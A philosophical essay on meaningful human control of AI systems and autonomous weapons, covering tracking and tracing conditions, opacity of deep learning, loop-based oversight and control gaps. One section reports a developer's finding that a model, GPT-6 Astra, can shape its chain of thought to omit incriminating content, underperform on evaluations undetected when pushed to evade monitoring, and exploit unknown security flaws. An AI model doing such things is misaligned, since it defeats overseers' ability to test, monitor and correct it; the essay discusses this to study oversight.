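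The tracking-and-tracing account does not depend on how this argument is settled, because the argument is about whether killing in this way is acceptable, not whether anyone is in control. The commander who launched an unlawful attack acted for bad reasons, but her weapon still counted as under control. The account can therefore be correct even if no weapon acts for the right reasons. It still needs an explanation of how a system can respond to reasons if the device in it cannot.

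### Having, representing and matching

The objection runs together three questions about a device, which have different answers for a self-driving car that slows down near a school.

| Question | What a "yes" requires | The car near the school |
|---|---|---|
| Does the device have reasons? | It treats something as counting in favour of an act | No, if this takes an attitude that machines lack |
| Does it represent them? | It has an internal state that stands for the reason and affects what it does | Partly: it represents the children and the speed limit, but probably not why the children's safety matters |
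| Does its behaviour match them? | It does what the reasons favour | Yes, if it slows down when it should |

On this account, the device must track people's reasons, so it doesn't need reasons of its own. Its behaviour must depend on those reasons and not just match them. A wild horse that shies away from anything small and noisy will reliably avoid children, which is what their parents want. But the parents don't control the horse, because it would shy away even if they wanted it to come closer. The car is different if it slows down because engineers and legislators wanted it to, and if they could change its behaviour when their reasons changed.

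Whether the device must also represent the reasons depends on how much people have left it to decide. A car in a walled lane doesn't need to represent cyclists, because the planners built the wall with cyclists' safety in mind. A car on an open street has to represent more, because nobody can arrange every encounter in advance. It still doesn't need to understand why certain facts matter, as long as it represents them and gives them the weight that people intended.

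### The reply from the whole system

The account's defenders can answer the charge of metaphor by pointing out that the tracking condition applies to people and devices together, so the device need not respond to reasons by itself. Others have also located morality or agency in the whole system. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) quotes the philosopher George Lucas, who held that acting morally and lawfully is up to the whole system, not just the machines in it. Kropp and Renner, in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, write that in healthcare a robot can act only together with the people who deploy and maintain it. With the thermostat, the owner has the reasons, the dial passes them on, and the thermostat does the heating. The whole arrangement then literally responds to reasons, because one part of it, the owner, can do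 so in the full sense.

This reply could apply to any machine, because adding a person to a machine creates a system that contains someone who can respond to reasons. The reply works only if that person's responses affect what the machine does.

This point has come up in a recent dispute about weapons. In 2023 the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued that critics of autonomous weapons wrongly assume that a weapon "decides" to kill much as a human does. In his view, a human determines which kinds of people and objects the weapon will target by programming it. Schwarz and Renic replied in the Harvard National Security Journal in 2025. They agreed that machines do not decide in the human sense, but denied that the critics' case depends on assuming they do. They are concerned that a machine takes over a role that used to require human judgment. Heller accepts that nobody can know in advance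 each target the weapon will engage, and Schwarz and Renic doubt that programming it is morally the same as deciding to kill someone in the moment.

Heller pointed out that soldiers already practise "reconnaissance by fire", shooting at an area without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic answered that such a soldier still understands what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility for it. They also described systems such as Project Maven, a US programme that nominates targets, in which a person may have to authorise as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. That person can respond to reasons, but it is doubtful that many of those responses affect what the weapon does.

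On the tracking-and-tracing account, Heller is right that people can make their judgments in advance, because control does not require them to be close to the act. But the machine then has to apply those judgments correctly in cases they never saw, and Heller's evidence that it can is weak. Schwarz and Renic note that he relied on one company's claim of 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects and another's claim of nearly 95% certainty in detecting weapons. The second figure came from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places like shopping malls. These figures are little help in predicting how well a machine would perform on a battlefield, where people hide and the enemy may tamper with the data.

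### Degrees of agency

A car seems to be more than a thermostat, even if it is less than a person. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, describes what lies between them by asking what functions a system can perform. He distinguishes several forms of agency, each within a limited domain:

- Basic agency means pursuing goals on the basis of representations of the surroundings. A simple robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has it.
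- Principled agency adds rules about how to pursue the goals, as when a footballer tries to score without breaking the rules of the game.
- Supervised and deferential agency adds an authority who can stop the agent or take over.
- Responsible agency adds the ability to understand criticism of what one does, and to defend it or change it in response.

Nyholm thinks a self-driving car has all of these kinds of agency except responsible agency. It pursues a destination using its sensors and an internal model, follows the traffic rules, and defers to a driver who can take over or to engineers who can update it. But it cannot discuss the reasons for and against what it does.

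Nyholm compares the car to a small child. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If a parent tells her to rake leaves and checks that she does it properly, they are acting together, even though the child does most of the work. A car that takes someone to the grocery store is like the child raking leaves, because a person chose the goal and people supervise how the car pursues it. When an adult gets a child to rob a bank with him, we blame the adult. Nyholm argues that we should likewise look for the responsible human in what he calls a human–robot collaboration.

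"Collaboration" may be too strong, since partners normally know that they are working together and the car does not. We could reach much the same conclusion by saying that people are responsible for the car because they use it as an instrument. Nyholm's scheme is still useful to the tracking account because it shows that a machine can represent facts, follow rules and defer to people without appreciating reasons. The account requires no more than these abilities from the device, as long as people actually supervise it.

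### When nobody is there

The hardest test for the whole-system reply is a machine that runs for long periods with no person involved. Suppose engineers install an automatic floodgate on a remote river, program it to release water slowly to protect a village downstream, and then leave. For two years the gate works as they intended. The engineers still seem to have control over it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think that control requires anyone to be nearby.

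In the third year, some families start camping on the riverbank, where even a slow release could drown them. The gate still follows its program. If the engineers monitor the river and can change the program that day, the system as a whole responds to the new reason. If they visit only once a year, the system may respond months too late. If nobody can reach or reprogram the gate, the system can respond only to the reasons the engineers thought of before they left.

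A camera that detected the tents would not help unless someone had programmed the gate to release less water when people are on the bank, an instruction a human gatekeeper would not have needed. The objection that devices cannot appreciate reasons is therefore strong here, because the people who could appreciate them can no longer act. The whole-system reply works only if people can notice new reasons and respond before the harm occurs. The longer a system runs alone, and the faster its surroundings change, the more the account would depend on the device itself to appreciate reasons, which critics say it cannot do.

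Nyholm limits his view in a similar way. He accepts that genuine responsibility gaps could appear if people lost control of a robot and could neither stop nor update it, and says his analysis does not cover such cases.

### Machines that state their reasons

Unlike a thermostat or a floodgate, a language model can list the considerations for and against an action, weigh them and reply to an objection. It might therefore seem to have the ability that Nyholm's car lacks.

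Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, gives grounds to doubt that a machine can respond to reasons. She starts from guidance control, as the tracking account does, but argues that only people who interact and communicate with one another can meet its two conditions. She relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that anyone who asserts something undertakes a commitment and has to justify it if others challenge it. On her view, AI systems process inputs and produce outputs but don't undertake commitments, because they don't recognise themselves or anyone else as members of a community whose members hold one another to account. If she is right, a language model that writes "I declined because the results are confidential" has produced a sentence in the form of a justification without committing itself to anything.

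The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers should want military robots to interpret human blame and respond to it appropriately, because the robots will sometimes make mistakes. A robot that changed its behaviour after criticism would do part of what responsible agency requires. Battaglia would presumably call this simulated, as she does machine ethics in general, and it is unclear what behaviour could persuade her otherwise.

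The tracking account can leave this dispute open because it does not require a machine to have guidance control of its own. Its defenders could accept Battaglia's conclusion that people must keep the ultimate authority over decisions about life and death. She also thinks her argument supports, at least in principle, the view that it is wrong to entrust such decisions to machines at all. That view needs further argument, because people might remain responsible for what they delegate to a machine even if the machine cannot bear responsibility itself.

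On this account, it is more useful to ask whether a language model's behaviour depends on the reasons it states. People can test this by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a model that manages a researcher's email declines a meeting and cites the confidentiality of her unpublished results. She could present the same request again after the results are published. If the model still declines and gives the same reason, its behaviour probably didn't depend on confidentiality. She could also change something the model didn't mention, such as the sender's name. If the decision changes, something outside the stated reasons affected it, much as the snow affected the classifier that was supposed to recognise wolves.

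Passing both tests would not show that the model treats confidentiality as counting in favour of anything, so the philosophical objection would remain. But it would give the researcher good evidence that the model represents her reason and acts on it. The model's explanations would then help her notice when it has misjudged what she wants and correct it. If the model failed, its explanations could make things worse, because she might approve decisions for reasons that had nothing to do with how the model made them.

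## Tracing when no one understands how the system works

The researcher who tests her email model one change at a time learns what it responds to, but not how it reaches its decisions. The company that trained it may not know much more about that. This is a problem for the tracing condition. If nobody understands systems that learn, perhaps none of them can be under meaningful human control.

### The opacity argument

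The worry is most pressing for deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of adjustable connections. We can set it out as an argument with three premises:

1. A system is under meaningful human control only if someone understands, or is in a position to understand, its capabilities and the possible effects of its use.
2. Nobody wrote the learned behaviour of a deep-learning system, and nobody can work out in detail how the system produces it.
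3. If nobody can work out how a system produces its behaviour, nobody is in a position to understand its capabilities and effects.

It follows that no deep-learning system is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can't accept this, because they claim that their ideas apply equally to automated decisions that rely on machine learning. Premise 1 is their own condition, so they have to reject premise 2 or premise 3.

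Premise 2 has good support. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could understand it but has too many connections to inspect, or too little time before a retrained version replaces it. It is opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it. During training, a network forms part of its own program from patterns in the data, and its developers may not know which parts were formed this way. Wood and Rebera conclude that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

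The requirement that someone be "in a position to understand" the system addresses some cases of opacity in practice. Suppose engineers need six months to review a model, but their company replaces it every six weeks. Nobody is then in a position to understand the current version, but only because of a schedule that the company chose and could slow down. More time would not help if the model were opaque in principle.

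It also matters who fails to understand the system. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, calls opacity "shallow" when a bank's customer cannot find out why a system rejected her application but the bank could. It is "standard" when the experts do not know either, and "deep" when they could never know. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) claims that humans cannot control AI without transparency, and supports this with the example of a biased system whose developers had not adequately disclosed its training data or how it selected features. But a failure to disclose is shallow opacity, so the example is a good reason to make developers disclose more but weak evidence about systems that the developers themselves do not understand.

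### What a person has to understand

Premise 3 is the weakest, because it moves from how a system works to what it can do. A person might understand a self-driving car in at least three ways:

- Inner workings: how the network gets from a camera image to a decision to brake.
- Behaviour across conditions: how reliably the car brakes in daylight, in rain or near a school.
- Limits: where reliable braking ends, including the conditions in which nobody has tested it.

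The tracing condition refers to the system's capabilities and effects, not its inner workings. A later restatement, in *Meaningful human control* (2021), requires "a proper moral and technical understanding". The person still has to understand the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects, although the new wording may sound more demanding.

A better argument than the wording is that knowing how a system will behave is more useful for preventing a crash than being able to follow its calculations. Nobody understands a sheepdog's brain well enough to derive its behaviour, but an experienced handler knows what the dog will do around sheep and can often tell when it is about to bolt. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled operator of an opaque system to an animal handler for this reason. By contrast, someone who could follow every calculation in a car's network, one at a time, might still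 have no idea how the car behaves on ice.

Knowing a system's limits is especially useful. A team that knows nobody has tested its car at dusk can keep it off the road after sunset. A team with much better data on daytime driving will still leave the car running into the evening if it has never asked where those data stop applying. Wood and Rebera hold that people should not deploy an opaque system without a minimal understanding of how it functions, what mistakes it might make and how severe they could be. If they understand it only partly, they should restrict where and when it operates and set it to decide cautiously.

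People can also impose a limit instead of discovering one. A mechanical governor that keeps a delivery robot at walking pace reduces the harm the robot can do, and the engineer who fits it doesn't need to know anything about the network. This works as long as the system has no way around the limit.

However, the comparison with a dog makes machines seem more predictable than they are. Handlers have generations of experience with dogs, while a software update can replace a car's network overnight. Learned systems also fail in ways that no animal would. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of adversarial attacks, in which someone changes a few pixels, perhaps too slightly for a person to notice, and the system's performance drops. Such a system can therefore fail in conditions that it normally handles well, and not only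 when conditions change, as from daylight to dusk.

Knowledge of a system's inner workings matters here as evidence of its behaviour and limits. Someone who knows that a classifier relies on snow can predict that it will mislabel a husky in the snow without testing it on one. Past tests don't support such predictions when conditions differ from the tests in some important way. So the tracing condition seems to require that people understand a system's behaviour and limits, and that they understand its inner workings only where they have no other good evidence of its behaviour and limits. Tests and imposed limits may be enough evidence for a car on a fixed route, but they may not be for a system that people use for almost anything.

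### Control over machine learning in science

Scientists face a similar problem when they rely on a network's results, and Ratti adapts both conditions to it. A method is under what he calls epistemic control to the extent that it responds to the standards of its field (tracking) and some scientist can explain how it works in terms the field accepts (tracing). His example is the polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory technique for copying DNA. Biologists can check each step against current benchmarks and explain how it led to the final result.

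This version of tracing is stricter than the original, because it concerns how a result came about as well as what the method can do. But Ratti treats control as a matter of degree, so a method that scientists can only partly trace is still partly under control.

Ratti argues against the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who claims that machine learning pushes humans away from the centre of science. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a person if that person cannot possibly know everything about it that bears on knowledge. Psychiatrists, for example, used to help choose which features of a brain scan a program should consider, such as the thickness of the cortex. A deep network can construct its own features, and psychiatrists may have no name for them. It also spreads each feature over many nodes, and each node contributes to many features, so no single part of the network corresponds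 to a given feature.

Ratti accepts much of this but denies that opacity always matters. In cancer genomics, researchers who want to explain a tumour need to know how its parts interact, and large networks do not show them this. Researchers who only want to sort tumours into molecular classes can check the network's classes against clinical and laboratory measures. Opacity therefore reduces researchers' control when they explain tumours but not when they classify them.

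He makes this argument only for tracking, but something like it should hold for tracing too, because the understanding a person needs depends on what they have to answer for. Müller observes that people who ask why a system made a decision usually want a justification and not just a causal explanation. He thinks we mainly want the people who use AI to be able to explain their *own* decisions. A researcher can justify her decision to trust the tumour classes by describing how she checked them. But those checks do little to explain why the network put a particular tumour in a particular class. To answer that, she may need to know something about how the network works internally.

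Ratti also replies that the network is only part of the system. People choose the problem, the data and the measure of success, and they can understand those choices. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 scans show tumours. At one setting, a program flags 90 scans, 85 of which show tumours. At another, it flags 160, 98 of which show tumours.

| Setting | Flags that are correct (precision) | Tumours found (recall) | Tumours missed | False alarms |
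|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about flagging | 94% | 85% | 15 | 5 |
| Quick to flag | 61% | 98% | 2 | 62 |

The person who chooses between these settings can understand what is at stake and answer for the choice without knowing how the network recognises a tumour. This is real control, but only over the totals, which would be the same even if all 15 missed tumours belonged to one group of patients.

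Ratti warns that biologists who use networks may start to put prediction ahead of explanation, their traditional aim, because networks are better at prediction. An organisation that deploys opaque systems could similarly start to count whatever its existing tests measure as "understanding". It would then easily meet the tracing condition, but the condition would not protect anyone.

### Knowingly relying on what one does not understand

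Understanding may not be needed at all, since a person who knowingly deploys a system they do not understand is responsible for that choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's coin toss example seems to support this, because the person who relies on the coin cannot blame it for the result.

But a person who tosses a coin understands it almost perfectly. They know that it has two about equally likely results and what will follow from each. So the coin meets the first part of the tracing condition, which an opaque system may not. A closer comparison would be pressing a button on an unfamiliar machine without knowing what it might do.

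Releasing a system that no one understands can be blameworthy. If a company releases a warehouse robot that it knows it does not understand, and the robot crushes a worker's hand, the managers cannot plead ignorance, because they knew they were ignorant. They are to blame for the decision to release it, but meaningful human control is supposed to also ground responsibility for what the system *does*. The managers may deserve blame because they released something that nobody controlled.

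Even this fallback does not always give us someone to blame, because deploying an opaque system is sometimes reasonable. Wood and Rebera describe a commander whose enemy is mobilising on several fronts. They treat judgment as a resource that fatigue and overload can exhaust. They argue that she should consider an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgment, and only after looking for alternatives that people understand better. She might let a system launch interceptors at incoming missiles when certain conditions are met. Suppose she does all this conscientiously and an interceptor destroys a civilian aircraft in a way she could not have foreseen. She still owes an explanation, but it would be unfair to blame her as we would blame a reckless commander.

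The fallback is weakest at prevention. People who know they will have to answer for a deployment have a motive to refuse, delay or restrict it, and this may prevent a good deal of harm. But once the system is running, managers who don't know what caused the last injury can do little to prevent the next one, short of withdrawing the robot, even if they very much want to. The tracing condition requires someone who is both able and willing to prevent harm, so people cannot meet it simply by accepting responsibility for their own ignorance.

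### What developers can establish about the most capable models

If the condition requires knowledge of a system's behaviour and limits, it matters how much anyone knows about those of the most capable AI models. A good deal of the public evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In May 2026, when the best models had reached the limit of what its tasks could measure, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

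Even within that range, an average is a poor guide to any particular task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, a model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person deciding whether to rely on the model would need to know which third their task belonged to. They would probably also want a success rate well above 50%, but METR explains that accurately measuring a 99% success rate would take many more tasks.

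Results do not transfer well between kinds of work either. In January, METR (2026) reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks. In March, METR (2026) examined how much errors in the human completion times might have inflated the figures for the best models. One approach suggested that correcting these errors could lower the figures by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

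METR has since updated its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one of these tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. When people no longer understand a system well enough to oversee it, an obvious remedy is to have AI help test it. For now, AI appears to be least helpful in deciding what to test, which is where people most need the help.

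Tests can also overstate what a model can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what models can do in real research. An overseer who believed these forecasts would trust a model with work it could not do, much like the commanders who overestimated their weapon.

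Access to a developer's internal data helps only to a limited extent. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined such data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence. The estimate concerns the pace of improvement rather than how any one model behaves, so it bears on tracing only indirectly. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, which makes the conclusions opaque to the public in Müller's shallow sense.

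The most troubling evidence for the tracing condition comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra. The company reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor but is harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Astra has more control over this text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could also deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it has not seen evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

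This weakens the reply to the opacity argument. The reply was that people can learn what a system does by testing it, without understanding its inner workings. But if a model can underperform on purpose without anyone noticing, a poor result no longer shows that it lacks an ability. To tell whether the result is genuine, developers probably need evidence about what happens inside the model. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. Imposed limits are also less dependable, since Astra, according to OpenAI, can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems when it has the right tools and access.

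These points don't show that premise 3 holds for every deep-learning system. A tumour classifier has no known tendency to hide its abilities, and researchers can check its results against other measures. For a model like Astra in open-ended use, probably no one currently understands its capabilities and effects well enough to meet the tracing condition, although someone might for a narrow task with firm limits.

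Developers' choices will affect whether this improves. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that humans could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping the chain of thought readable. If developers could have kept a model's reasoning readable and chose not to, their responsibility for later harm might trace back to that choice, as the pilot's does to the check he skipped.

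## How the account differs from human-in-the-loop oversight and engineering control

A readable chain of thought protects people only if someone reads it and can act on what they find. Regulators often try to ensure this by requiring human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), the term usually refers to people who oversee a system while it runs. In the tracking-and-tracing account, designers and legislators can also contribute to control, long before anyone switches the system on. The account also differs from the engineering view that a machine is under control if it follows its controller's commands, and from a recent proposal to judge machines by the risk they pose.

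### Where the person sits

Loop-based approaches to oversight classify systems by a person's place in the process. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. People who approve each decision tend to rubber-stamp when there are too many, those who monitor for long periods tend to lose attention, and those who review only aggregate results tend to learn of individual harms late.

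A person's position in the decision process is easy to check, but it does not show whether that person's reasons affect what the system does. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), drawing on reports from 2024, describes officers who approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as 20 seconds. They mainly confirmed one demographic characteristic and did not examine or understand how the system had classified the target. Every decision had a person in the loop, but the officer would probably have approved the output even if the system had mistaken a civilian for a fighter, so the arrangement seems to fail the tracking condition. Someone higher up might still meet the tracing condition.

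A person on the loop can be just as ineffective. The Parliament Magazine gives the example of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, and its operator had stopped supervising it. The car alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to react.

Developers may also have a motive to exaggerate a person's role. *Humanwashing* (2026) notes that one regulation excluded systems in which a human played a part. This encouraged people to describe a system as having a human in the loop without explaining what the human did.

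### What human reviewers do in practice

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that was not programmed for fairness as one that was. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. These reviewers responded to reasons, but not always to the ones that the oversight was supposed to protect.

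The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence or none. The European experiment fits this pattern poorly because its participants were also professionals.

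Some of the measured rates are also low. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public and found automation bias in fewer than one case in ten in both groups. It measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they noticed problems the system had failed to report, which is much of what a person on the loop has to do.

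These experiments also reveal little about what happens to reviewers over months or years. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Users who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention and lose skills they no longer practise. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem as an irony of automation, in which the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's position paper relies partly on self-reports and early studies, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If they are right, a reviewer could keep the same position in the loop for a year and lose control in that time. To meet the tracing condition, an organisation would then have to keep testing what its reviewers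 understand.

### Control without live oversight

Having a person in the loop may be neither sufficient nor necessary for control. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that is "off the loop", meaning nobody can guide or override it after launch. He thinks a demand for direct control over each attack amounts to a disguised ban. For example, it would rule out existing anti-missile systems, many of which work without a person in or on the loop.

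Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and construction sites, or launch it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. She can also restrict it to a small area, require several sensors to agree before it fires, and program it to deactivate after an hour. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, where people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the firing loop, where the weapon carries them out. He argues that control requires people only in the policy loop.

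Wood calls a system *will-extending* if people use it to carry out their own decisions and understand it well enough to predict roughly what it will do and to limit it. A system is *will-offloading* if people defer to it instead of using their own judgment. His main example of will-offloading is software that recommends targets. An officer who sees the recommendation before forming a view, and trusts the software more than her own judgment, may authorise every strike without really deciding anything. So even though the anti-tank weapon has nobody in the loop, it could be under better control than software whose recommendations an officer must approve.

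The distinction seems to depend more on how people use a system than on its type. Wood accepts that design and training can prevent officers from deferring to decision-support software. It should also be possible for a commander to defer to a weapon. If she launched the anti-tank weapon on its default settings without considering the area, she would have offloaded her judgment before the launch.

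Wood thinks many systems are under meaningful human control without tracking the relevant moral reasons. He imagines a smart thermostat that adjusts his office's temperature to how warm he feels. One day he wears a thick sweater, so it cools the room, although a visiting colleague could become ill from the cold. Wood holds that the thermostat is still under his control and that he is at fault for not considering his colleague. Defenders of the tracking condition can agree, because the whole system includes Wood, who could have recognised the moral reason and changed the setting that morning.

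Wood's stronger criticism is of the 2018 paper's claim that autonomous weapons fail the condition because they cannot track legal reasoning. He replies that international law does not require weapons to do this, and that a commander can apply the law when she decides where and when to launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven should accept this, since the commander is also part of the system.

The tracking condition is still useful for judging what happens after launch. Suppose a road crew unexpectedly takes out a bulldozer that night to clear the way to a hospital. If the weapon deactivates within the hour and the commander had good grounds to expect no such vehicle, her control was arguably sufficient. Wood wants narrow limits on time and place, and excludes weapons that learn in the field. He also uses anti-tank mines to show that control does not have to be exercised in real time, but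 they are a less convincing example, because a mine that stays armed after a ceasefire no longer responds to the reasons of the soldiers who laid it, however carefully they chose the spot.

### Following commands

Wood also claims that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over it, but uses it negligently. Wood's sense of control is close to the engineering one, since the gun fires exactly when the person pulls the trigger.

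Engineers typically design a controller to compare a system's state with a target and reduce the difference, as cruise control does with a car's speed. They can measure how closely the car holds 100 km/h more exactly than anyone can test whether a system responds to reasons. But if the car holds 100 km/h perfectly while it approaches stationary traffic in fog, its speed matches the driver's command but doesn't respond to his desire to arrive alive, which is a reason to slow down.

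A system can also respond to human reasons without following a command. Suppose a driver presses the accelerator instead of the brake as a child steps into the road, and the car's software overrides the pedal and stops the car. The car has responded to a reason that the driver, the designers and the legislators all had.

Other accounts of control cover more than single commands. In 1985 the traffic psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels. Drivers plan the trip at the strategic level, carry out manoeuvres such as overtaking at the tactical level, and steer, brake and accelerate at the operational level. Each level constrains the ones below it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who drew on these levels for their proximity scale, derived a definition of control from them. By this definition, a person controls a car to the extent that it responds to their plans, manoeuvres or operations,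 and loses control only when it responds to none of these.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio objected that this definition is too easy to satisfy. A passenger who types in an address would be in control as long as the car went there, even if she had no idea how it drove and could not prevent a dangerous turn. They also objected that it does not distinguish human controllers from machines. Software that steers and brakes would have operational control of the car, but nobody can hold software responsible for a crash. This criticism is a little unfair to Michon, who was describing a driver's tasks and not the conditions for responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio admitted that it was unclear how far his levels amount to a general notion of control.

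The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea of supervisory control, in which a person directs a computer that runs a process itself. The supervisor plans the task, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the results. The second complaint hardly applies, because Sheridan gave the person and the computer different roles. The first complaint may still apply, since a supervisor could do all this without seeing that others may rightly hold them responsible for the outcome. Sheridan's model also centres on the supervisor, whereas a system can meet the tracking condition by responding to people who never operate it.

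The word "loop" can make oversight sound more like engineering control than it is. *Humanwashing* warns that people increasingly confuse feedback loops with control processes. For example, a reviewer whose corrections help retrain a model is part of a feedback loop, but has not controlled any decision the model has already produced.

### Acceptable risk instead of responsibility

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, philosophers at the University of Groningen, think the debate has focused on the wrong problem. They argued in 2023 that there are no responsibility gaps, and that people should worry about control gaps instead. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, extend the argument to organisations. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which a machine or an organisation did something for which blame is fitting, although there is no human whom anyone could blame.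 They argue that this is incoherent:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
2. If there is a reason to attribute blame, it must be possible to attribute it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people believe in responsibility gaps. Sometimes the harm was an accident and blame is not fitting. In other cases, people overlook someone who is indirectly to blame, such as a negligent engineer. People also compare machines with human adults, as Sparrow did in his example of the surrendering soldiers. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a machine without moral agency is more like a young child, whom we do not blame.

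In their view, a machine has a control gap when the causal control it has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is roughly what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control, and how much of it a machine needs depends on risk. A drunk driver exposes others to unacceptable risk, but a careful driver who crashes because the sun dazzles her may not. A machine has a control gap exactly when it poses a risk that is morally unacceptable for a machine of its kind. The standard may be stricter for machines than for people, because we might forgive human weaknesses but not similar faults in a machine. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close control gaps, and they can violate it even if no accident happens.

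Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close a control gap. The first two increase the control that the machine or organisation has or imitates, and the other two reduce the control it needs.

| Method | How it closes the gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | The agent can recognise moral reasons and act on them | A company with a structure that makes it fit to bear responsibility |
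| Meaningful human control | Operators understand the machine and can influence it | A driver who can correct a partly automated car in time |
| Safety engineering | Barriers prevent harm or limit it | Software that caps the financial risks employees can take |
| Social control | Rules restrict where or how the agent operates | A requirement to keep drones away from built-up areas |

Meaningful human control here is mainly a remedy for machines that still have operators. The 2018 account is broader because planners and legislators can also provide control. The rule about drones, for instance, could help a drone meet the tracking condition.

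Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, has since proposed replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with those of an epistemic responsibility gap, where it is difficult to identify who is to blame, and a control misalignment, where control is not distributed as it should be. This revision brings him closer to the tracking-and-tracing account. After a crash, for example, investigators may be unable to tell whether the manufacturer or the operator is to blame. The tracing condition should make such epistemic gaps rarer, because people have to meet it before anything goes wrong.

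### What a risk standard leaves out

The incoherence argument depends on how Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a responsibility gap. *Responsibility gaps* instead defines it as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories let us attribute and the amount that robust intuitions suggest someone should bear. Such a mismatch is possible because either the theories or the intuitions could be wrong. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) attributes the problem to how we think about responsibility rather than to advanced technology. Even if that is right, someone still has to arrange who will answer for a particular machine.

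People also want an explanation, not only someone to blame. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, but having many responsible people is little help to a victim if none of them can explain what happened.

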